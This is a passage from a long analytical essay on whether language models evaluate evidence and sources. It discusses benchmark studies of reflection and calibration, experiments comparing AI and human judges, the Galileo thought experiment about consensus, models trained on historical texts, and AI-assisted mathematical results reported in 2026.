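Agreement alone can't show how a model judged an outlet. It may have repeated what NewsGuard or other people wrote about the outlet, which is consensus-tracking applied to sources. It may have marked the outlet down because its headlines promise shocking truths. Or it may have considered whether the outlet corrects its mistakes. Invented outlets would help to separate these possibilities, since nobody has written about them. One could have a sober style but never correct an error, while another could be lurid but print corrections every week. A model that went by wording would prefer the sober one.

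Most readers also trust or distrust a newspaper because of its reputation and tone, and have never looked for its corrections page. So even if Loru and colleagues are right about how the models reached their ratings, the models might still be able to apply better criteria when a task requires them. The earlier version also had models look up further information or consult other AI systems before deciding. This is a fairer test in one respect, because much of evaluating a source is looking things up.

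The experiment is not entirely independent of the sceptical thesis, because Quattrociocchi is an author of both papers and both use the term "epistemia" for what they find. Another group could check the models' agreement with experts, but the explanation for it comes from people who already doubted that the models evaluate anything.

A model might also treat a source differently depending on how someone presents it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports in its title that models' biases towards the two are inconsistent. A consistent bias would be easier to correct, since a user could make the same adjustment each time.

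Experimenters could test whether a model notices copying, which rating outlets one at a time doesn't show, by giving it two versions of the hundred documents about the church fire. In the first, all ninety web pages repeat the guidebook's misspelling of the vicar's name. In the second, the name is correct everywhere and the pages share no other mistakes. A system that only counts documents will give the same date with the same confidence both times, while one that treats shared mistakes as a sign of copying will give the ninety pages less weight in the first version. A sceptic could object that such a model had merely read about this method in books on editing manuscripts, but most human editors learned it that way too.

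### Sixteen models and a hidden pattern

In *Reflection-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models track a changing situation and their own mistakes in it. They adapted seven tests from cognitive psychology and gave them to 16 models current in late 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o1-preview, DeepSeek's R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and four sizes of Qwen 2.5. The tests have adjustable settings, so a model that had read about a test would still have to discover the particular rule or probability.

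In one test, the model matches a card to one of four others by shape, colour or number. Nobody tells it which feature counts, but it learns after each choice whether it was right. The correct feature changes without warning after every 12 cards. Average accuracy across the models was:

| Cards | Correct feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Shape | 80% |
| 13–24 | Colour | 44% |
| 25–36 | Number | 26% |
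| 37–48 | Shape | 76% |
| 49–60 | Colour | 47% |
| 61–72 | Number | 45% |

Someone choosing cards at random would score 25 percent. Li and colleagues found that the models kept going back to sorting by shape after the rule had changed, and even the two best models did much worse on the third rule. The models received evidence that they were wrong but often failed to act on it.

The models did better when there were only two options. One option gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the two swapped halfway through the test. The weaker models kept choosing the option that was now rewarded less often. Most models repeated a choice that had just been rewarded and switched after one that hadn't, which is a simple form of revision.

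Li and colleagues then tested what they call meta-reflection, the ability to find an overall pattern across many rounds of choice and feedback. One option always won and the other always lost, and they swapped roles every two turns. No model discovered the pattern within 20 swaps. Switching after each loss doesn't help, because the player reaches the winning option one turn late and wins only once before the next swap. Over 40 turns this strategy wins 20 or 21 times, no better than tossing a coin, whereas a player who saw the pattern would win almost every time.

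This is a striking failure for models that could solve difficult mathematical problems, but the test probably doesn't measure reflection on one's own beliefs. A one-line program could pass it from the third turn, without assessing its own methods, by always choosing the opposite of whatever was rewarded two turns earlier. A person who had stopped paying attention might fail the test and still be good at examining her opinions. The result shows that these models missed a pattern in their surroundings and didn't treat a long run of identical mistakes as a reason to try another approach.

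The scores also don't show that the models are incapable of doing better. GPT-4o averaged 63 out of 100 on the other six tests when Li and colleagues told it to reason step by step, and 53 when it could answer as it liked, with the same weights both times. Averages also ranged from 69 for the best model to 40 for the smallest model with its weakest method of answering. A fixed inability that came from how language models work would not explain these differences.

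### Confidence and self-report

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, provides some evidence about calibration. Writing in early 2026 in the discussion on Leiter Reports, Franz-Peter Griesmaier quoted its 2025 abstract, which reports that leading models showed low accuracy and low calibration. He gave their accuracy as 2 to 14 percent. Another contributor pointed out that a whole generation of models had appeared since such tests were first published.

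Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers according to the confidence the model stated. If group *k* contains *n* of the *N* answers, and the model was right about a share *a* of them but claimed confidence *c*, the overall gap is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert a_k - c_k \rvert$$

Suppose a model assigns 90 percent confidence to 80 answers and gets 12 of them right, and assigns 30 percent confidence to another 20 and gets 2 right. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.64, which is very large. Developers could remove the gap by training the model to assign 14 percent confidence to every answer, since it got 14 of the 100 right. But its confidence would then give no indication of which answers were more likely to be right, just as a forecast that gives the same chance of rain every day doesn't show which days are more likely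 to be wet.

This trick doesn't work on a second measure, which is how often the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the example, this figure is about 53 percent. A model that always reported 14 percent confidence would score 50 percent, the same as chance. A model that evaluated its answers well should score much higher, even on questions so hard that it was usually wrong.

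Other evidence comes from what models write while they work. A contributor to Leiter Reports says reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, appear to go back when they detect a possible mistake. He warns that this text may not faithfully represent the model's computation, although it clearly improves performance. Experimenters can test whether a step matters by changing it. For example, they can delete a line identifying an addition error. If the model then gives the wrong total, the line contributed to the right answer, but if the total is still right, the line may have had no effect.

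An experiment on introspection must also compare the model's report with something inside the model. Researchers could secretly alter a model's internal state, much as the surgeon altered Truetemp, and ask whether it notices anything unusual. A correct answer would be weak evidence of introspection if the alteration had already affected the model's text, because the model could infer the change from that text, as any reader could. If the model answered correctly before the text showed any sign of the alteration, and did not give the same answer when nothing had been altered, its report would probably depend on its internal state.

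### Judges and law students

Experiments also bear on Leiter's claim that language models decide cases like law students because judges leave their real reasons out of their opinions. Leiter didn't name the research he had in mind, but *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) fits his description. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and to law students. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it.

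Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The students had shown the same pattern, and the judges the opposite. Posner and Saran tried to make the model more like the judges by telling it to consider sympathy, or by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Neither worked, as the model would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

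In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post about the study, Posner and Saran (2025) conclude that the model's formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture". They say that the AI model Claude wrote the post and that they lightly edited it. The conclusion goes too far, because the experiment varied only the instructions, not the architecture or the training. The experiment also doesn't test Leiter's explanation, which would require comparing models trained on different texts.

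The behaviour has at least one other plausible cause. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model asked to decide an appeal may take this as an instruction to apply only the law. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides some support for this. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2024 and 2025, with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments involving about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide on the basis of justice, whereas people balanced the two.

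The models almost certainly had access to considerations beyond the law, since they could switch to deciding by justice, but they did not balance those considerations against the law. Katz and Zamir also found that asking models to predict a judge's decision, or to consider sympathy, made them somewhat less formalistic, though still far more rigid than people. This is a little more encouraging than Posner and Saran's findings.

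The judges may not have been evaluating the case better. A judge who is lenient because the defendant seems sympathetic may be showing mercy that the law ought to allow, or he may resemble the juror who believes a witness because of her reassuring voice. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a 2026 lecture in which Posner reported another experiment, about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a case. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules correctly every time. Posner thought this might be a weakness as well as a strength, and asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges. The answer depends on what judges are for, which comparing verdicts cannot settle.

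Posner also said in his lecture that AI systems give plausible legal arguments that may not be what motivated their decisions. He describes judges the same way, saying their opinions tell an "official story" that differs from how they really decide. If people who give misleading explanations can still be intelligent, a misleading explanation can't show that a model lacks intelligence.

#### Ignorance and further training

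One reply to Leiter was that the models are ignorant and not unintelligent. The strength of this reply depends partly on whether judges' unstated reasons leave any trace in the documents. Suppose that among cases of equal legal merit, sympathetic defendants win 60 percent and unsympathetic ones 40 percent. No opinion mentions sympathy, but newspapers describe the defendants. A reader who compared the newspaper reports with the verdicts could infer that something other than the law was involved. If a model had the same documents and failed to infer this even when asked, it would not just be ignorant. It would have failed to evaluate its sources, because it accepted the reasons given in the opinions. Much of the missing information is also in print, since legal scholars have been writing about judges' unstated reasons for a century.

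Leiter also argued that progress would not solve the problem, because models train only on words and cannot access considerations that judges leave out of their opinions. Another contributor to Leiter Reports answered that training now involves much more than imitating published opinions. Models can already learn to criticise their own drafts according to written principles, and developers could include principles that go beyond the law. He had no doubt that someone could train a model to produce judgments more like those that legal realists expect, although he didn't want models to replace judges.

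*The Judge Variable* (2025) describes an experiment that could test part of this. It trains separate models on the past decisions of individual judges, and a general model on similar cases from many judges, then compares their verdicts on the same case. If a judge's own model predicted her new decisions better than the general one, her record would contain information about her habits that the law doesn't supply. Even then, the model might learn her habits, such as being harsher in some months than others, without learning the reasons for them.

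Language models can also produce legal work that looks sound but isn't. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 was over 97 percent accurate at finding dates, parties and procedural steps, and its rulings looked professional to non-experts. But human judges found serious faults in the legal analysis and said the work would be "disqualified outright". One said it looked legitimate until you read it carefully. This is close to what Quattrociocchi and colleagues mean by plausible wording taking the place of evaluation. However, the judges noticed the problem because the answers were bad, so the study provides no evidence for the further claim that evaluation would still be missing if the answers were good.

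### What physicists don't write down

*Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) makes an argument like Leiter's about science. It draws on a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper. Their decision depended mostly on tacit knowledge built up through conversations within a closed group of experts. Collins and Thorne argue that language models don't have access to these conversations, so the models' understanding is least secure when scientists are still forming their views and have written little down.

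Judges publish reasons that may mislead, whereas physicists may publish nothing about a paper they think is not worth answering. Someone who searched the literature would then find the paper but no criticism of it, and could easily conclude that nobody had found anything wrong.

An intelligent outsider would start in the same position as the model. A Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had never met anyone in the field might also take the fringe paper seriously. But she would probably know that she was an outsider and that researchers sometimes ignore work they hold in contempt, and she could call someone in the field. A fair test would therefore check whether a model treats the published record as a poor guide here, and whether it looks for someone who knows more or lowers its confidence. Checking only whether it dismisses the paper would measure whether it had been exposed to the field's informal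 opinions.

Collins and Thorne also discuss the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors, and you choose one. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers to let you switch. Switching wins two times in three. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a deliberately silly variant of this puzzle, but about a year later language models solved it. Collins and Thorne deny that the models had become better at reasoning. They think the models succeeded because people had written about the variant in the meantime, or because developers had corrected the answers by hand.

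They then invented a new variant and gave it to a panel of models and a panel of people, and the two panels' responses differed starkly. They also describe "overshadowing", in which an established answer is so dominant that models keep giving it after a small change to the problem has made it absurd. For instance, if the three doors were made of glass and you could see the prize behind the one you had chosen, a system that repeated the famous advice to switch would lose you the prize.

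A failure of this kind is good evidence that a model is relying on a familiar answer without checking that it fits. Collins and Thorne's explanation of the later successes is less well supported. They predict that models will soon match people on the new variant too, again by finding the answer in something people wrote. So they treat failure as a sign that the models lack intelligence, but attribute later success to human writing. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the models had really improved. Researchers could test this by keeping a new variant unpublished and giving it to each generation of models. If later models did better, they couldn't have learned the answer from discussions of that puzzle, although discussions of similar ones might still have helped.

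## Whether a system trained on received opinion can depart from it

A system that learns from what people have written might be unable to tell them anything they don't already believe. Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that language models are limited in this way. They imagine a model in 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo for defending the view that the earth moves around the sun. The model has learned from everything published by then, and someone asks it about Galileo's view. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

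1. A language model's answers reflect how often its training texts make each claim.
2. By 1633, far more texts put the earth at the centre of the universe than the sun.
3. So the model would reject Galileo's view.
4. People can hold a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence, and then look for new evidence to support it.
5. A language model can't do this, because it has access only to its texts.
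6. So people can produce new knowledge and language models can't, apart from lucky accidents.

Felin and Holweg add that the model couldn't distinguish an unpopular truth from a popular falsehood. They think it would be more likely to endorse the astronomer Tycho Brahe's widely read claims about astrology than Galileo's view. They wrote in 2024 about the systems of the time and allow that future systems might reproduce the human abilities they describe.

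### What the evidence of 1633 supported

The argument treats rejecting Galileo as an obvious failure. A Vatican Observatory article accepts much of the argument, but notes that the model's imagined verdict on Galileo sounds like the Inquisition's, which called his view "foolish and absurd in philosophy". The article jokes that the Inquisition tried Galileo because its AIs recommended it. The comparison matters because most educated people in 1633 would have given the same answer as the model, and many of them were intelligent.

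They also had some good reasons. Galileo had seen through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the moon, which meant it circled the sun. This ruled out Ptolemy's system but not Brahe's, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a stationary earth. Brahe's system and Copernicus's can give exactly the same positions for the planets in the sky, so more accurate tables of those positions couldn't decide between them.

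The stars seemed to favour Brahe. If the earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should shift slightly back and forth over the year, but nobody could detect this shift, which astronomers call parallax. Copernicans answered that the stars were too far away. But stars also looked like small discs, and for small angles

$$\frac{\text{width of the star}}{\text{distance from earth to sun}} \approx \frac{\text{apparent width of the star}}{\text{parallax}}$$

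Brahe thought a middling star was about a sixtieth of a degree across. He saw no parallax, though he would have noticed one of roughly that size. On Copernicus's theory, the star therefore had to be wider than the distance from the earth to the sun, or more than a hundred times as wide as the sun. The star's apparent width was an optical effect, but nobody in 1633 properly understood this. Astronomers first measured a star's parallax in 1838. Galileo's favourite argument for the earth's motion, that it causes the tides, was wrong.

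A model that sided against Galileo in 1633 could still have been intelligent, depending on why it did so. A model that followed the arguments and one that merely counted texts would both have given that answer. But only the first would change its answer if someone gave it the 1838 measurement of stellar parallax, while another thousand copies of Ptolemy would influence only the second.

### Believing against the evidence

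Premise 4 relies on cases in which someone was right despite the evidence. Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that people couldn't either. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought it impossible. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, Samuel Langley's attempt failed publicly, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. Felin and Holweg say that nobody who matched belief to evidence should have believed in powered flight. They call this gap between belief and evidence a "data-belief asymmetry", and argue that new knowledge depends on it.

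The evidence against flying machines seems weaker than they suggest. The birds LeConte cited show how much weight muscles can lift, but a machine can use an engine. Someone who evaluated his argument carefully would have been less confident in it than he was.

The Wrights also didn't need to think flight was likely to try it. If an experiment costs $1,000 and success would be worth $1 million, it is worth doing even with a 1 percent chance of success, because the expected return is $10,000. So someone can match every belief to the evidence and still test unlikely ideas.

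Felin and Holweg admit that they deliberately chose an example in which the unpopular belief was right. People who tried to build perpetual motion machines also held a belief against the evidence and ran experiments. The Wrights differed in that they divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and tested each part. So premise 4 is more convincing as a claim about testing beliefs than as a claim about holding them without evidence.

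Premise 5 is therefore the important one. A model that only produces text can't build a wind tunnel, but developers can connect a model to a laboratory or a proof-checking program, which gives it information that isn't in any of its texts.

### What training rewards

Premise 1 is roughly true of a base model's default answers. But the model's answers depend on the preceding words, as with the flat-earth pamphlet, so if it were given a passage that began like one of Galileo's books, it would probably continue by arguing for his views.

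Training also rewards more than counting. If a model guesses each digit in a printed table of Jupiter's positions at random, it incurs a penalty of −log 0.1, about 2.3, per digit. A model that has learned to calculate the positions incurs almost none. Training therefore favours calculation when texts record something a model can calculate, even if their authors are wrong about why planets move. But this wouldn't make the model say that the earth moves, because Brahe's system, in which the earth stays still, can give the same positions. A base model asked about Galileo would still imitate the way people usually answered.

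Post-training can change these default answers in either direction. In one common method, developers reward the model for good answers but penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best compromise gives each answer *y* a probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the original probability, *r* is the reward, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Suppose a base model gives the majority's answer 99 percent of the time and the correct answer 1 percent of the time. If a program gives the correct answer a reward of 1 and the majority's answer 0, and β is 0.1, then the odds of the correct answer increase by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. The model would then give the correct answer more than 99 percent of the time. If human raters reward the majority's answer instead, the same method almost eliminates the correct one.

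Felin and Holweg allow that a model may produce new knowledge through "random flukes", but they understate how much these flukes matter. If a correct answer has a 1 percent chance of appearing on each attempt, it will appear at least once in 100 independent attempts about 63 percent of the time, and a reliable check can then pick it out. Evolution also depends on selecting useful accidents. But if nothing can check the answers, there is no way to tell which one is correct.

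### How models flatten opinion

There is good evidence that models often make opinion look more uniform than it is. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialities and where they had studied, and asked them to predict each philosopher's answers to 100 survey questions. Shi and Haupt scored the answers from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and measured how much they varied.

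| Source | Average variance per question |
|---|---|
| Human philosophers | 0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 |

Across all seven models, the variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times lower than among the humans. On ten questions, Claude's answers did not vary.

Low variance isn't necessarily a mistake, however. If 60 percent of philosophers accept a view and their profiles give no clue about which ones, the best guess is the same for everybody. More generally, if *Y* is a philosopher's answer and *X* is the profile,

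$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

Someone who always gives the average answer for a profile reproduces only the first term, the variation between profiles. The second term is disagreement among people with the same profile, which no one could predict from the profile alone.

The stereotypes that Shi and Haupt found are a clearer fault. The models exaggerated differences between groups of philosophers and removed much of the disagreement within them. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, the strongest correlation between a professional attribute and a view was 0.29, which means the attribute explained only about 8 percent of the variation in the view. In GPT-5.1's answers, the correlation between specialising in the philosophy of biology and accepting a biological account of personal identity was 0.93. Specialists in ancient philosophy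 were 26 percentage points more likely than others in the survey to favour an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the models' answers the gap averaged 68.9 points.

These comparisons have limits. The human philosophers answered only 19 percent of the questions, probably choosing ones they knew about, and some specialities had fewer than five members in the sample. Shi and Haupt also ran the models at a temperature of 0, which removes random variation from their answers.

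Training Llama further on real philosophers' answers made the pattern of correlations between its answers more realistic, but reduced their variance from 0.042 to 0.028. The model now gave the same answer for every philosopher on 15 questions. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated answers to surveys of the public. General post-training removed half of the spread in models' answers while hardly improving accuracy. After further training on survey data, answers for Western, educated and rich populations kept 70 to 87 percent of their spread, but answers for Nigeria kept 11 percent.

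Discussion between models can also produce too much agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, starting each model agent with the answer a real participant had given beforehand. In one of two sensitivity checks made after unblinding the results, agent groups reached full agreement 34 percentage points more often than the human groups, or 44 points more often when the agents used a reasoning mode. About a fifth of the people never posted, whereas the agents almost always did, but the gaps were nearly the same in the other check, which matched the groups for participation. Agreement among the agents didn't track whether they were right.

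*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that a narrower range of answers can be an improvement. For example, a model should not preserve the variety of wrong answers to a sum. Philosophers' disagreements about God or personal identity are different, because no accepted check shows which answers to remove. But these experiments mostly asked models to imitate people. A model that imitates people badly might still be able to reject a common belief when asked for its own assessment and given evidence against the belief.

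### Models trained only on old texts

A direct test of the Galileo argument would be to train a model only on old texts and see whether it could reach later discoveries. Telling a modern model to forget those discoveries isn't enough because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

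Several groups have instead built models from old texts, though with cutoff dates later than 1633. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained one, Talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. According to Willison's *Introducing talkie* (2026), they taught it to follow instructions using questions and answers drawn from old reference works. This avoids modern chat data, which could have introduced later ideas.

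Leakage of later text into the training data is hard to rule out because old books often survive in later editions, with modern introductions and notes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for TypewriterLM, a model meant to contain no information from after 1913. The test measures how well a model predicts descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on old texts predicted later events less well, but the decline began shortly before their cutoff dates. A modern AI model selected the events, so the test favours events covered in modern models' training data.

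*Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies a related test to a model of classical Chinese. It uses year-by-year histories written after the model's 1840 training cutoff, and compares how well the model predicts the text about earlier and later years. Relative to a modern reference model, its predictions worsened gradually instead of suddenly at 1840. The decline began before 1840 because the court chronicles that dominate its later training material end in 1820. For four general-purpose models without such a cutoff, the same measure barely changed, staying between 0.99 and 1.01.

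These tests are useful, but knowing events is different from knowing ideas. A single modern footnote explaining relativity would hardly affect a model's knowledge of events, but it could ruin a test of whether the model can rediscover relativity.

The closest experiment to Felin and Holweg's involves GPT-1900, whose base model learned mainly from text written before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model card for one version, describes training it to explain why the nineteenth-century physics it learned can't account for observations such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light releases electrons from metal. That version's peak score was 0.58, and a later version did better.

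This score doesn't show that the model made the discoveries independently. The standard base model includes some data from after 1900, according to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a version its developer made to avoid this. The physics models build on the model described in *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which was further trained on physics texts from before 1905. By 1905, Max Planck had proposed that matter emits and absorbs energy in fixed amounts, the idea that began quantum physics.

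The task also identifies the problematic observations for the model, and noticing them can be much of the discovery. A model rewarded for finding contradictions might also report them where none exist. A better test would mix real anomalies with observations that nineteenth-century physics can explain, and check whether the model could tell them apart.

Failure would be hard to interpret too. GPT-1900's base model was trained on 22 billion tokens, whereas Felin and Holweg give an estimate of 13 trillion for the largest models of early 2024, nearly 600 times as many. A model might fail to rediscover quantum physics because it was trained on too little text to reason well, not because its texts were old. So none of these models yet shows whether a system trained on received opinion could have sided with Galileo for good reasons.

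### New results in mathematics

Felin and Holweg also wrote that a language model is "not able to generate new knowledge or solve new problems". Mathematics in 2026 provides the strongest evidence against this.

The early results were modest. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several of the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Liu (2026) says in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that people generally regard the solved problems as easy ones. One was the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

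Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia then worked through 700 Erdős problems that a database listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia addressed 13 of them. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had published solutions. Liu counts four new solutions. Thirteen out of 700 isn't a success rate, because the count combines solving problems with finding old solutions, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 were open. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the team cautioned that many of the problems were still listed as open because the literature was obscure rather than because they were hard.

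In May, an internal OpenAI model produced a far more impressive result by disproving a conjecture of Erdős. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number is at most *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The model constructed arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with more than *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Nine mathematicians verified the argument, and Liu says that many consider it worthy of a top journal.

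In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. According to the conjecture, a map built from polynomials can be reversed if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. The counterexample meets this condition but sends different points to the same place. It disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which remains open.

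In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced after attempting about 4,000 problems. About half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a checking system he presents as his group's own, found mistakes in all eleven manuscripts for which he gives results. This is a reason not to count all of the other 711 as discoveries, though it doesn't establish their error rate.

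The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker exists in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The checks establish that the proof is correct but don't explain it. Written versions would run to more than 250,000 pages.

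Someone might credit this proof to Alpöge rather than to Claude. In a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz thought that Alpöge played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the two to a skilful jockey on a fast horse. According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* contrasts this work, in which an expert guided Claude for months, with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do without expert guidance, although people have checked them less thoroughly.

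Felin and Holweg could also reply that the models only recombined existing ideas. The Riemann proof reportedly draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and if a proof they had failed to find for 167 years isn't new knowledge, hardly any theorem is. The objection is stronger when a model may have received the main idea from somebody else. In August, OpenAI released results on ten open problems, and researchers in the field suggested that key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work.

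### New results, false beliefs and new questions

A new result needn't contradict what most people believe. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. A system that repeated the majority view would therefore have been right about the hypothesis without being able to prove it.

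| Result in 2026 | Relation to the existing conjecture | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | Contradicts it | Nine mathematicians verified it |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Contradicts it in three or more dimensions | A proof checker confirmed it within a day |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Confirms it | Several proof checkers accepted it |

The unit-distance and Jacobian results contradict conjectures, but mathematicians treated both as unproved, so neither result overturned something they considered established. Mathematicians also agree on what counts as a counterexample, so once a model had found two points that its map sent to the same place, it didn't matter how many texts favoured the Jacobian conjecture. Galileo's critics had no such check, and they thought they already knew that the earth stood still.

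Aletheia corrected a false belief on a small scale when it found eight old solutions to problems that the database listed as open. A system that counted statements about these problems would probably have agreed with the database, because few documents showed otherwise. However, Aletheia only had to recognise a proof, not decide between experts who disagreed about what the evidence showed. The mathematical results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't produce new knowledge. They provide much less evidence about whether a model could reject a false consensus that no one can quickly disprove.

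Felin and Holweg consider formulating a problem a higher form of intelligence than solving one, and they see no sign of it in AI. The work on the Riemann hypothesis is not a counterexample, since Riemann posed the problem and Alpöge chose to work on it. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after graduating from Harvard in 2014, Alpöge told an interviewer that solving it was his dream.

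An earlier result, which Anthropic described in August 2026, comes somewhat closer. It was a discovery about the zeta function, the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unintended by-product of another request. Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis itself. It was sceptical of the new finding at first, but then offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Nobody had asked for this result, so Claude had at least picked out something worth reporting. But the request had supplied the subject, and whether a system needs goals of its own to choose a subject is a further question.

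## What makes a goal a system's own

Some of the best-known definitions of intelligence mention goals, but a definition can do so without requiring that the goals be the system's own. John McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Suppose one person lifts a heavy stone onto a wall, and another gets one up there by working out where to put a lever. Both achieve the goal, but the person with the lever relies more on the computational part. Under this definition, it makes no difference whether they wanted the stone on the wall themselves or an employer told them to put it there.

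McCarthy also thinks that intelligence occurs in various kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines, and that whether a machine is intelligent is not a yes-or-no question. He doesn't explain what having a goal involves, and that may be a matter of degree too.

### Goals in an observer's description

In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton (2001) complained that his field had neglected to make AI systems responsible for their own decisions. In a note written the same week, he argued that a system can maintain its knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. This is close to the evaluation requirement, but he didn't ask for systems that choose their own goals.

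In *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), Sutton adopts McCarthy's definition and adds an account of goals. He argues that a system has a goal if an observer understands it better in terms of its outcomes than its mechanism. A homeowner can predict a thermostat by assuming it will keep the house at a constant temperature, while a repairer has to know how the switch works. So the thermostat has a goal for the homeowner but not for the repairer.

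Sutton credits this idea to Dennett, who calls it taking the "intentional stance". In a passage quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett describes treating the object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, explains that any object counts as an intentional system if taking this stance is useful for predicting its behaviour, whether or not it "really" has beliefs.

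Sutton's account makes intelligence depend on the observer. A beginner can best predict a chess program by assuming it wants to checkmate him, but its programmer may predict it better by following the code. The same program would then be intelligent for the beginner but not for the programmer. Likewise, people would have no goals for an observer who could follow every neuron, which was also a problem with Vannacci's test.

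The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a way to avoid this. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he points out that one mechanism explains everything a thermostat does. Its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and nobody has to mention 68 degrees as a goal. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he contrasts this with an animal that looks for food in many different ways, in response to different senses. Even a physiological description that followed every neuron wouldn't reveal what these behaviours have in common. Saying that the animal is looking for food does, and it also helps to predict what the animal will do next.

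Sutton cites a similar test from William James, based on whether a system changes its means to reach the same end. An air bubble rising through water stops when it meets an upturned jar, but a frog keeps trying until it finds a way round. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine that fails this test, a robot programmed to fire a laser at anything that looks blue. It seems to want less blue in the world, but it would also fire at a blue hologram, which a laser can't destroy, and it wouldn't look for the projector. Its makers may have had a goal in building it, just as a carpenter has a goal in using a hammer, but that doesn't give the robot or the hammer a goal.

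### Legg and Hutter's formula

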